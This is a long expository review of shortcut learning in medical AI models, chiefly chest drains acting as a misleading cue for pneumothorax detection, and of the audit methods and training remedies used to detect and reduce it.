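A radiologist discovered the drain problem while reviewing the model's errors, and the team marked drains throughout the test set only afterward. Reviewing errors first saves work because people label only the patterns that the review finds. But the reviewer has to recognize those patterns, and can easily overlook a dangerous subgroup that appears only a few times.

Clustering can help by sorting the cases first. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called internal features, before it calculates a score. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort all the test films labeled as pneumothorax into groups with similar features. They did this with two, three, four and five groups. For each number of groups, they picked the two groups of more than 100 films whose error rates differed most. They then kept the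 pair whose centers were farthest apart.

Drains appeared in 17% of the films in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. Anyone comparing the two groups would probably have noticed the drains.

The same procedure found little in MURA, the collection of arm and hand X-rays. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, and degenerative joint disease appeared in 12% and 8%. Yet the network did much worse on degenerative joint disease than on abnormal cases overall. Clustering can therefore miss even a common subgroup on which a model performs badly.

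### Slice discovery

Later refinements of this idea are called slice discovery, where a slice is a subgroup of similar cases. Olesen, Weng and colleagues used slice discovery in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) to explain why chest X-ray models perform differently for men and women even when the training data contain equal numbers of both.

They compressed the model's internal features for each film to 128 numbers, using an extra layer trained on the same diagnosis so that the numbers would keep the information the model used. They clustered films with and without the disease separately, then ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 for disease, 0 for no disease). For a patient with the disease, a prediction of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01, and a prediction of 0.2 gives 0.64. People then looked for differences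 between the best and worst clusters.

For pneumothorax, the clusters suggested that drains affected the model's performance. The paper reports more drains than average in the worst cluster of films with a pneumothorax and fewer in the worst cluster without one, which is the reverse of what reliance on drains should produce. This may be a wording error, because the model gave consistently higher scores to films with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

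There is better evidence that reliance on drains explains the model's performance gap between the sexes. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain, so a model that relied on drains would produce more false positives among men. The model's AUROC differed significantly between the sexes on an ordinary test set, but not on one balanced so that the same share of men and women had drains.

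The researchers repeated the search for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, and noticed heart monitor wires. They marked wires on 100 films from each of four clusters.

| Films | Wires in the worst cluster | Wires in the best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |

A model that treated wires as a sign of atelectasis would produce this pattern. But the researchers didn't add or remove wires, so another feature of monitored patients could be responsible. Non-experts made these labels, and other diseases also differed between the pneumothorax clusters. Olesen and colleagues point out that other shortcuts, unlike drains and wires, may not be visible.

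It can be harder to work out what the images in a slice have in common than to find the slice. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) sorted chest X-rays into 15 groups. In some groups, a model that detects an enlarged heart was right less than 60% of the time, compared with about 90% in most groups. The groups didn't match the patients' recorded age, sex or ethnicity well, so it is unclear what the difficult X-rays had in common.

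Their result for skin lesions shows another weakness of the method, which groups images partly by the model's own predictions. One group contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the model classified only 5% of them correctly, so it must have called nearly all of the harmless lesions malignant. When cancer is rare, any group of lesions that a model flags as malignant will consist mostly of false alarms, whether or not the lesions share a hidden cause.

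Clustering on internal features may also miss problems in the image signal, such as noise or blur, because training encourages networks to suppress them. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, therefore cluster films by their mix of coarse and fine detail. AUROC varied more between their clusters than between random groups of the same sizes, sometimes nearly twice as much.

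### Editing the image

Patients with and without a drain differ in many other ways, so a difference in their scores may not be due to the drain. One can avoid this difficulty by editing one thing in a film and comparing the model's scores before and after.

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, edited chest X-rays to remove the pneumothorax but keep the drain used to treat it. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures, trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. The user outlines the pneumothorax as the area to change and the drain as the area to preserve, then asks for an X-ray without acute disease. The user has to outline the drain because the generator, like many classifiers, has learned to associate drains with pneumothorax. An earlier editing method without this safeguard could remove the drain along with the pneumothorax.

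One test used a classifier trained on an archive in which only 1% of films showed a drain without a pneumothorax. The real test set had 16 such films, and editing the pneumothorax out of films produced 628 more. The classifier's accuracy was 93.3% on the real test set but 17.9% on the edited films, where it still reported a pneumothorax in about four of every five.

Poor editing could produce the same result if parts of the pneumothorax remained visible. As a control, the researchers used a classifier trained on other data to outline both pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so poor editing can't explain most of the first classifier's errors. The method's main limits are that someone must already suspect the drain and that every film needs outlines.

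Weng and colleagues erased the device from images that showed one and added it to images that didn't, leaving the disease unchanged. The table gives the average change in predicted probability for networks trained with the device in 75% or 50% of the positive images.

| Device | Positives with device in training | Change in either direction | Fall after erasing | Rise after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
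| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Drain | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The pacemaker network with balanced training still changed its predictions by 0.12 on average, but the increases and decreases almost canceled out. The editing itself probably caused some of that change, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. The drain results also depend on which edit an auditor makes. Erasing drains had almost no effect on the network with 75% skew, but adding them raised its predictions by 0.10, so an audit that only erased drains would have missed this effect.

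Cooke and colleagues used a generator, RoentMod, to add diseases to normal films and test whether a model uses one disease as evidence of another. A radiologist and a trainee judged 93% of 800 edited films realistic, though they saw no real films for comparison. Of the four models tested, Ark+ was the least affected by unrelated diseases, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentile points.

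The researchers then trained a new network on 65,315 real films and 136,000 synthetic ones. On NIH and MIMIC-CXR films, its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a network trained only on real films. On outside data, its AUROC was 1% to 11% higher for five of six conditions. When they repeated the editing test, most of the unrelated increases had disappeared. But each edited film showed only one added disease, and the new network tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. Similarly, a network trained on films edited to show either a drain or a pneumothorax, but never both, might learn that a drain rules out a pneumothorax.

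A model can also wrongly infer the treatment from the condition. *PRISM* (2025) describes a generator that removes medical devices from X-rays. A classifier continued to report devices after the generator had removed them, probably because it had learned that patients with fluid around the lungs often have devices. Retraining with edited images corrected this in the examples shown. If a network reports drains partly because it detects a pneumothorax, its labels are a poor basis for testing whether another model relies on drains.

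### Ranking concepts in multimodal models

Image editing tests one suspicion at a time. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested tens of thousands of concepts at once in models that accept both images and text.

One method starts with a long list of words, including the 20,000 most common in English. A separate model rates how well each word matches each image. For each word, researchers look for a corresponding direction in the tested model's internal features and calculate how much a small step in that direction would change the model's answer. They repeat this on resampled sets of images and keep the words with a statistically reliable effect.

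When researchers asked a model to distinguish normal from abnormal chest X-rays, "wiring" was among the top concepts. The X-rays that best matched this concept showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. They call this an obvious shortcut, but it isn't one if the labels count devices as abnormal, as those in the MURA dataset do.

The evidence for skin images is stronger because the researchers also edited images after ranking the terms. "Tattoo" and a term for bleeding under the skin ranked high for malignancy, and both corresponded to the blue or purple ink of surgical markings. Drawing dots that resembled these markings on generated pictures of skin raised the model's estimate of malignancy. On darker skin, this happened whether or not the prompt included worked examples, but on lighter skin it happened only without them. The results of an audit with one prompt may therefore not hold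 for another.

The researchers also tested concept ranking on simple shapes, using models that had learned to treat a certain feature as evidence against the answer. In the audit images, that feature accompanied the answer instead. Concept ranking identified the feature's true effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that looked only at which features accompanied the model's answers. Concept ranking did badly on concepts of position, such as left and right, and it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial developers rarely give.

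### Removing inputs from record models

In health records, the simplest test is to remove the inputs that may contain treatment traces. Removing them one at a time can be misleading, because a single dose of an antibiotic may leave an order, a nurse's entry and a pharmacy charge. A model that loses only the order can still use the other two, so its AUROC may hardly change, as the winners of the 2008 pneumonia contest found. An auditor therefore needs to remove all the inputs that reflect the same decision at the same time.

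Retraining a model without the inputs that reflect treatment shows whether it can predict well without them, while withholding them from a finished model shows whether that model relies on them. The kidney injury model in the Veterans Affairs study didn't need time stamps to score well, yet the predictions of some finished versions changed greatly on records with altered times and fewer blood tests. A hospital that wants to know whether its current model depends on treatment therefore needs to test that model, not a retrained one.

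To test whether a model depends on treatment, one can, for example, change "antibiotic ordered" from yes to no in a patient's record and run the model again. But this can create a record that no real patient would have, such as one with an infusion but no order for it. The model's prediction for such a record may not match its prediction for a patient who was never treated.

A fall in AUROC after removing the treatment inputs doesn't necessarily mean the model is faulty, because treatments can also carry real information about the patient's history. It helps to calculate the change separately for patients who were still untreated at the prediction time. If AUROC falls overall but holds steady for these patients, the removed inputs were mainly helping the model recognize patients who were already being treated.

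### Comparing with physiology and checking storage times

One can also train a comparison model on physiological measurements alone, such as pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and test both models on the same patients at the same moments. If the original model performs better only after treatment has started, its advantage probably comes from clinicians' actions. In the Michigan sepsis study, the Epic model performed slightly better than a model that didn't use clinicians' orders, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order.

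A model that uses only physiological measurements still receives some traces of treatment, because oxygen therapy raises the oxygen level and drugs change the pulse and blood pressure. If the model also uses laboratory values, an auditor can limit how much it learns from which tests were ordered by including only tests that every patient gets on a fixed schedule.

To find out whether a model relied on information entered after the prediction was made, an auditor has to check when each input entered the system. For a sample of past predictions, the auditor can use storage times to rebuild the record without anything staff had not yet entered, then compare the new scores with the original ones. For the models that "predicted" hospital deaths from billing codes, this would remove every code assigned after discharge. But an antibiotic order that was already in the system would stay in the record.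 To find out whether a model depends on such orders, the auditor still has to remove them or score patients before treatment, as the Michigan researchers did.

### Heat maps and importance scores

A heat map colors the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. It can reveal a shortcut in a distinct place, such as a text marker in the corner of an X-ray. It is less useful for drains, because the tube may lie so close to the collapsed lung that a highlighted patch could mean the model used either. Janizek and colleagues add that heat maps don't show which property of an object matters and can't easily represent something spread across the whole image, such as brightness.

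Heat maps also take a long time to review, and some may reveal little about the model. Cooke and colleagues cite studies in which the maps stayed nearly the same after researchers replaced the network's learned values with random ones. Such maps probably showed edges in the picture rather than how the network reached its answer.

For record models, importance scores rank inputs by how much they contribute to predictions. They can expose a crude leak quickly, as they did with the blood pressure drugs in the Maine hypertension model. But a model can depend on treatment even if no treatment input ranks high, because it may spread its reliance across, say, ten inputs that reflect the same decision to treat. Many importance scores also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the predicted risk, or whether it is a legitimate predictor.

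### Encoding a trace and depending on it

A model encodes a trace if someone can recover the trace from the model's internal features. It depends on the trace if changing the trace would change its answer. Tests of layers, such as the MedCLIP probes, mainly detect encoding, and a model can encode something that has little effect on its answers.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) gives an example with sex and race. In a network that detected diseases on chest X-rays, patients' sex was clearly visible in the direction along which the internal features varied most, and race appeared in directions along which they varied less. Plots of the network's final scores showed no obvious pattern for either. This is a reason to doubt that the network relied on them, though a weak dependence could be hard to see in a plot.

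One way to test whether encoding an attribute affects a model's behavior is to vary how strongly the model encodes it. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) trains many versions of a model that encode age more or less strongly, then checks whether unfairness changes with the strength of the encoding. In the original data, the relationship was weak but statistically significant, with an absolute rank correlation of 0.22. Developers could vary the encoding of drains in the same way, but a hospital that has bought a finished model can't retrain it like this.

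Another way is to erase the information and see whether performance falls. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) removed the directions for age and sex from the features of six models and retrained a simple classifier on what was left. AUROC fell in all 12 combinations of model and disease. But aging and glaucoma both change the optic nerve, so erasing age could also erase real signs of glaucoma.

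To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each patient with a healthy person of similar age and, where there was enough data, the same sex. Within these pairs, age no longer helped to predict the disease. In one glaucoma dataset, erasing age and sex had lowered AUROC by up to 0.09, but after matching on age the drop was no longer detectable. The classifier had therefore been using age as a shortcut. If the drop had remained, the signs of age and disease would have overlapped in the features. However, the dataset provided only 79 pairs, so a small overlap could have gone undetected.

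The same test could work for drains by pairing patients with and without a pneumothorax who have the same drain status. It would need repeating whenever a hospital adapts a model to its own data. In Sharma's experiments, further training on the small glaucoma dataset left AUROC unchanged but nearly doubled how closely the scores followed age in healthy eyes.

A hospital that can see only a model's scores can check whether patients without a pneumothorax get higher scores if they have a drain, as they did in the study by Olesen and colleagues. Sharma does the equivalent for age, looking at whether scores rise with age among people without the disease. Some patients with a drain but no pneumothorax may have just recovered from one, and their lungs may still look abnormal, which could also raise their scores. If the hospital can run the model on edited films, it can erase the drain from these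 patients' films and see whether the scores fall.

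## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A remedy for treatment traces should improve a model's results for untreated patients, but it will usually lower its score on an ordinary test set. The table shows how large this trade-off can be in the invented archive of 1,000 X-rays. It compares a model that makes the best use of both the lung's edge and the drain with one that uses only the edge.

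| | Edge and drain | Edge only |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all pneumothorax patients | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, treated | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, untreated | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Estimated chance of pneumothorax, visible edge and no drain | 23% | 44% |

Ignoring the drain lowers the model's performance by 0.19 for treated patients and raises it by only 0.04 for untreated ones. The change in the estimated chance of pneumothorax matters more. If a hospital set its alarm at a 30% chance, the model that uses the drain would miss every untreated pneumothorax, while the edge-only model would catch 70% of them. The lower performance on treated patients does little harm in a triage tool.

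### Choosing inputs, labels and patients

The remedies that take the least effort change the data before training begins. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to fix the prediction time in advance and then check, for each candidate input, whether staff would have known it by then. This check requires help from clinicians and the people who run the record system. The researchers suggest drawing timelines for individual patients, based on when the system stored each entry, to imitate what a live model would receive.

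Billing codes from earlier admissions usually pass this check, though hospitals may still edit them while negotiating with insurers. A problem list, which clinicians keep during a stay, also works if each entry has a time stamp. MIMIC-IV has no problem list, so researchers using it can't fix a model of same-stay outcomes this way. The check also excludes some facts that doctors knew on the first day, such as a broken leg or a burn, if they appear only in the final codes.

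Ramadan and colleagues didn't measure how the rule affects a model's accuracy. The rule also leaves in any treatment trace that already exists at the prediction time, such as an antibiotic order or a drain.

Developers can delete a drug from a model's inputs, but its correlates remain. Someone who takes lisinopril also tends to have regular visits and blood tests to check the kidneys. A model may be able to infer the prescription from these, just as models in the 2008 pneumonia contest could recover a deleted diagnosis. Developers can check for this by training a second model to predict the deleted drug from the remaining inputs. Success isn't proof of a leak, since blood pressure itself also predicts who gets the drug. Success is more worrying if the second model relies mainly on how often people visit a doctor.

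Deleting the drug can also discard useful information. A prescription may indicate a long history of high blood pressure, for example, which helps forecast heart attacks. Developers can keep some of that information by adding blood pressure readings from before the treatment, if they have them. If the forecast has to guide treatment, they also need a causal estimate of the drug's effect.

Changing the label addresses a different part of the problem, which is finding people whom doctors have not diagnosed. In the UK Biobank study, models trained to predict blood test results found more undiagnosed people with abnormal values than models trained to predict recorded diagnoses. This is the clearest measured benefit for this group, but it depended on testing every participant, which few hospitals do.

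Developers can also look for more untreated cases, such as X-rays taken before the drain went in. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* uses one CheXpert film per patient and favors films that go against the usual pattern, such as a pneumothorax without a drain. Balancing an existing archive by discarding films wastes more data. In the invented archive, the smallest group is the 36 untreated pneumothorax patients, so making all four combinations of disease and drain equally common would leave 144 of the 1,000 films. Editing images can supply missing combinations, as in the retraining with RoentMod, but the network may then learn to rely on flaws in the edits.

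### Outlining the disease in training images

An ordinary label indicates that a film shows a pneumothorax but not where. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested whether outlining the collapsed lung, and nothing else, on training films makes a network less dependent on tubes. They also recorded which test films showed a tube so that they could compare films with and without one.

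The test set contained 3,062 chest X-rays from a Munich hospital, taken with patients lying on their backs. Of these, 677 showed a pneumothorax on one side, and 170 of the 677 had no chest tube. The researchers compared several systems, including two prototypes that classify an X-ray and also locate the pneumothorax.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training films | 112,120 | 75,067 |
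| Share of pneumothorax films with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| AUROC, all one-sided cases | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUROC, with a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| AUROC, without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The AUROC for untreated patients rose by 0.23, and the gap between the groups shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. The score for treated patients rose too, so this remedy did not reduce accuracy. The weighted averages of the subgroup scores match the overall scores, which suggests that the researchers compared both groups with the same negatives and that the gap did not shrink because the negatives were split by tube.

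They also ran the most demanding comparison, between patients with a pneumothorax but no tube and patients with a tube but no pneumothorax. Algorithm 1 could not distinguish these groups at all. Algorithm 2 did significantly better, at least when the air gap was wider than 1 cm.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the outlines. Algorithm 1 learned only from public films, and software had extracted the labels for many of its positive cases from reports. Algorithm 2 also learned from films taken at various clinical sites, and expert radiologists had verified the outlines on all its positive cases. Some public-data systems trained without outlines did better than Algorithm 1, with AUROCs of up to 0.778, even though Algorithm 1 had outlines on nearly half of its positive films. Better labels and more varied films may explain much of the gain. About 3% of Algorithm 2's training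 films also came from the hospital that supplied the test set, but this is probably too few to matter much.

The main drawback is the labor required. Algorithm 2 needed outlines for 3,993 films, drawn partly by medical students and checked by radiologists. Some pneumothoraces were too small to outline, and Algorithm 2 still relied on chest tubes for those under 1 cm. For larger ones, the influence of tubes was no longer statistically significant, but only 101 of these patients had no tube, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

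Outlining the disease does not require anyone to know which shortcuts the archive contains. Rueckel and colleagues argue that it could therefore suppress unknown shortcuts too, but they tested it only on tubes. The commercial product that showed no gap was instead trained to report the drain as a separate finding, which requires the developer to anticipate that drains could be a shortcut.

### Reweighting and worst-group training

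If developers know which training films show a drain, they can make the rare combinations count more. The usual weight for a film with label y and drain status v is

u(y, v) = P(y) × P(v) / P(y, v).

P(y, v) is how often the combination occurs in the archive, and P(y) × P(v) is how often it would occur if drains were unrelated to the disease.

| Group in the invented archive | Films | Weight | Weighted total |
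|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 64 | 0.17 | 10.9 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 36 | 2.48 | 89.1 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 45 | 2.18 | 98.1 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 855 | 0.94 | 801.9 |

After weighting, the chance of a pneumothorax is 10% with or without a drain, so using the drain would not help a model trained on the weighted films. The model would give a film with a visible edge and no drain the correct 44%. The drawback is that training depends heavily on the 36 untreated pneumothorax films, which now carry 89% of the total weight of the pneumothorax films. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the 100 pneumothorax films are equivalent to only about 45 equally weighted ones, so chance details of the untreated films have more influence on the model.

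GroupDRO, or group distributionally robust optimization, goes further. Instead of the average error, it minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: the largest L_g(θ) among the groups g.

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and L_g for the average training error in group g. If untreated pneumothorax has the highest average error, training concentrates on it until another group's error is higher. Ordinary training would give the 36 films in that group 3.6% of the total weight.

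*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) found that training to minimize error in the worst group fails if applied naively to large networks. Such a network can memorize every training example, so its error is close to zero in all groups during training and the method has nothing to correct. The poor results then appear only on new examples. Stopping training early, or penalizing large weights more strongly than usual, restored the benefit. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

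Results for chest X-rays are less encouraging. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) compared methods on protected groups of patients and found that none did better than simply balancing the data. GroupDRO did not significantly improve results for the worst-performing group, and methods that forced the groups' error rates to match made performance worse for every group. Treatment differs from a protected attribute such as sex because doctors choose it in response to disease, but the result is still a good reason to try simple balancing before more elaborate methods.

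Both reweighting and GroupDRO need a drain label for each training film. Some methods instead guess which films need more weight. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a model once, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first round got wrong. In the fairness comparison, Just Train Twice tended to produce worse and less well-calibrated models.

In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead infer the groups from the images, after learning from a small set whose groups are known. They added the inferred groups to five existing training methods and tested how well each detected fluid around the lungs in CheXpert X-rays. Accuracy in the worst group rose by 1.9 to 13.3 points for four methods. The fifth, which retrains only a network's last layer, had the best results without the inferred groups, but adding them lowered its accuracy in the worst group by 3.2 points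 and its average accuracy across the two classes by 8.5. The groups were based on features such as age, sex and the view of the X-ray, so the results for drains could differ.

### Penalizing features that reveal the trace

Reweighting removes the link between drain and disease from the training data, but a network may still learn to use the drain by chance when few films carry most of the weight. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, add a penalty to the weights. An auxiliary label marks the unwanted feature during training, and the finished model doesn't need it. Training minimizes

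Σ u_i × (error on film i) + α × MMD².

The weights u_i come from the formula above. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how differently the network's internal features are distributed in films with and without the trace, and α sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

The penalty works properly only with the weights. In the unweighted archive, pneumothorax is far more common among patients with a drain than among those without one, so making the two groups' features look alike would remove information about the disease as well as the drain. After weighting, the disease is equally common in both groups, so the penalty no longer conflicts with detecting it.

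Makar and colleagues tested the method on pneumonia in CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They selected training X-rays so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table shows AUROCs on test data with the same pattern and on test data where sex did not predict pneumonia.

| Training method | Same pattern | Sex not informative |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
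| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Penalty within each diagnosis, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Adding the penalty to the weights raised AUROC by 0.06 on the shifted data and lowered it by 0.01 on the data with the original pattern. The comparison with ordinary training is harder to interpret. An ordinarily trained network is free to use the shortcut, so it should do well when the pattern holds, but its AUROC was only 0.71 and varied widely across the five repetitions. Unstable training may explain some of this poor result.

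The penalty in the last row compares only patients with the same diagnosis, in line with the condition that Veitch and colleagues derived. It is sound in theory for this task, but it did worse. Makar and colleagues suspect that each small batch of training films contained too few of each kind to measure the difference reliably.

The method assumes that the disease and the unwanted feature don't cause each other, which is reasonable for pneumonia and sex but false for a pneumothorax and its drain. Because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, the penalty could discourage the network from using signs of size, even after weighting. The experiment gives no separate result for a subgroup comparable to untreated patients, so how much this would reduce accuracy is unknown.

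### Learning from a clean teacher

In distillation, one network (the student) learns partly by imitating another (the teacher). Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, first train the teacher on a small set of images without the shortcut, then train the student on the large set that contains it. Probes like those in the MedCLIP study estimate the diagnosis at each stage of both networks, and the student's training error includes the difference between its estimates and the teacher's. This penalizes the student for being confident at a stage where the teacher is still unsure.

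The training set had 2,914 CheXpert films, half with a pneumothorax and half with no findings, with artificial marks added as shortcuts. The teacher trained on a fifth of the films, without the marks. The mark most like a drain is a small square in a random position. The table shows how much more often each network detected a pneumothorax on films with the square than on films without it, so lower is better. The columns show how strongly the square was associated with the disease in training.

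| Training method | 75% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| GroupDRO | 0.11 | 0.70 | – |
| Just Train Twice | 0.15 | 0.67 | – |
| CutMix | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Distillation | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

CutMix replaces patches of training images with patches from other images and needs neither clean films nor labels for the shortcut. It did about as well as distillation when the association was weakest. After training with a perfect association, the AUROC on films without squares was 0.70 for ordinary training, 0.76 for distillation and 0.78 for CutMix. A network that had never seen the squares scored 0.75, so distillation did not visibly reduce performance on these films.

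CutMix was much less effective against a square in a fixed position, and it failed against faint noise spread across the whole image. Distillation still worked well against the fixed square, but against the noise it left a gap of 0.38 in the network's sensitivity. Distillation also depended on guiding the student's middle layers. When the student imitated only the teacher's final answers, the gap for the random square was 0.42. GroupDRO might have done better if the researchers had tuned it to these data instead of using recommended settings.

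These results don't show that distillation works for drains. The "clean" films came from an archive where many pneumothorax patients have real drains, so the teacher may have learned to use the drains and the student may have learned this from the teacher. To prevent this, a developer would need several hundred films in which drains are no more common among patients with a pneumothorax than among those without one. Boland and colleagues found that a larger teacher set gave better results. The main practical advantage of distillation over reweighting is that developers don't need drain labels for the student's films.

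### When every treated patient has the disease

Weighting the groups can't help in the extreme case where every pneumothorax patient in the training data has a drain and nobody else does. Two of the four groups are then empty, so the formula for their weights divides by zero. Something other than the labels has to make the model rely on the lung rather than the drain.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire created this situation with 1,152 CheXpert films. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither. They used an existing network, unchanged, to turn each film into 768 numbers. They trained only a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

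Their remedy requires a direction in this space of 768 numbers that corresponds to the drain. One way to get it is to average the numbers for films with a drain, do the same for films without one, and subtract. If w is the classifier's list of weights and v is the drain direction, the simplest version of the training objective is

diagnostic error + λ × (w · v)².

The product w · v is how much the score changes when a film's numbers move one step in the drain direction. A large λ pushes this product toward zero, so the classifier's score barely depends on the drain. The 768 numbers can still contain information about the drain, because the penalty affects only whether the classifier uses it.

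The researchers also tried to find the direction without giving the system labels for which films had drains. A second program broke the network's activity into 12,288 features, and the researchers kept the 120 that best separated films with and without a pneumothorax. A language model then examined the five films that most activated each feature, with the relevant areas highlighted, and rated whether the feature was evidence of a pneumothorax or a cue that merely accompanied it.

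The researchers gave the language model two versions of the instructions. When they told it that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, it selected 24 features. When they didn't mention drains, it selected 38, including heart monitor wires, text markers and image borders as well as tubes. They used the selected features to sort another 600 films into those with strong and weak signs of the unwanted cues, and calculated the directions from the difference between the two groups. Penalizing eight directions worked better than penalizing one, perhaps because drains vary in position and angle.

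The main measure was accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3%, and the same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%. Penalties based on known drain labels closed most of this gap. Several versions that used the language model's selections matched or exceeded the balanced result.

This is impressive given that the training data contained no counterexamples, but the method also relied on other data that did. The 600 films used to calculate the directions had equal numbers of each combination, including 150 untreated pneumothoraces, and assembling them required drain labels. The researchers also chose the penalty's settings on a balanced validation set. A hospital with that many untreated cases could add them to the training data instead.

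The test was small too, with 25 patients in each combination, so the difference between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. Even the balanced result is only slightly better than guessing between two answers. The worst group might be drained patients without a pneumothorax, so an improvement there wouldn't necessarily help untreated patients. Methods that erase the drain direction from the 768 numbers also came close to the balanced result, so knowing the direction seems to matter more than using this particular penalty.

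### Errors in the drain labels

Most of these remedies require labels for which X-rays show a drain, at least for a small set, and researchers often use a neural network to produce them.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* kept only the films that its drain detector scored above the 90th percentile or below the 10th percentile of validation scores. If scores across the whole archive were distributed like the validation scores, this discarded about four films in five. The selection also favored films with an obvious drain or nothing resembling one, so the remaining films were easier than those in a hospital.

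*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a much better detector, with 97.1% accuracy and 100% sensitivity on test films from NEATX, a set of drain labels for the NIH collection. But Pedersen and colleagues note that NEATX covers only films with a pneumothorax. The detector then labeled other NIH films and films from other hospitals, where patients may have different tubes and lines. That accuracy may not hold there, and the paper warns that the predicted labels could contain errors.

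*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) collected terms such as "pigtail catheter" and "thoracostomy tube" from radiologists, searched the MIMIC-CXR reports for them, and trained a detector on the resulting labels. Applying the detector to NIH films closely reproduced the gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found with hand-made labels. The report-derived labels were therefore good enough to reveal a large problem, though correcting one is harder.

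Suppose a detector applied to the invented archive misses 10% of drains and wrongly reports one on 5% of the films without. After reweighting by these labels, about 27% of the pneumothorax patients would actually have a drain, compared with 7% of the others. Perfect labels would have made it 11% in both groups. Because the drain would be almost four times as common among patients with the disease, using it could still improve the model's predictions. A developer who checked the balance with the same faulty labels would not detect the difference.

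Radiologists should label at least the test films by hand, even if a network labels the training films. Researchers can then use a few hundred hand-labeled films to check whether a remedy has worked for untreated patients, even if the training labels still contain errors.

### Reporting rules and regulators

Reporting guidelines already cover some of this. Authors who follow TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for papers on prediction models, report how and when they measured each predictor. If relevant, they also report patients' treatments and how the analysis handled them. Reviewers who use PROBAST, a tool for judging such papers that has been updated as PROBAST+AI, check whether every predictor is available when the model is meant to be used. Neither tool is aimed at a drain in an image, which is available at that time but still misleading.

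Ramadan and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI in their own study but want papers to include something more specific, a short "variable availability statement." It would name the source of each type of input, say when that input is assumed to be known, and explain how this fits the intended use. The statement would add a paragraph to each paper, and it would have shown which studies in their review used diagnostic codes from the same stay.

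Medical device regulators approach the problem as one of bias. According to Boland and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers in its guidelines to explain how their metrics ensure patient safety, how they will deal with newly discovered sources of bias, and how they will tell users about biases that could affect performance. The European Union's AI Act requires testing and monitoring of high-risk systems, including those in health care. As Boland and colleagues describe them, these rules don't specifically require separate results for treated and untreated patients.

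They add that FDA approval often involves showing that a new system is practically equivalent to an existing one. If the existing system also relies on drains and the test films come from an ordinary archive, both systems could score well and still miss the same untreated patients.
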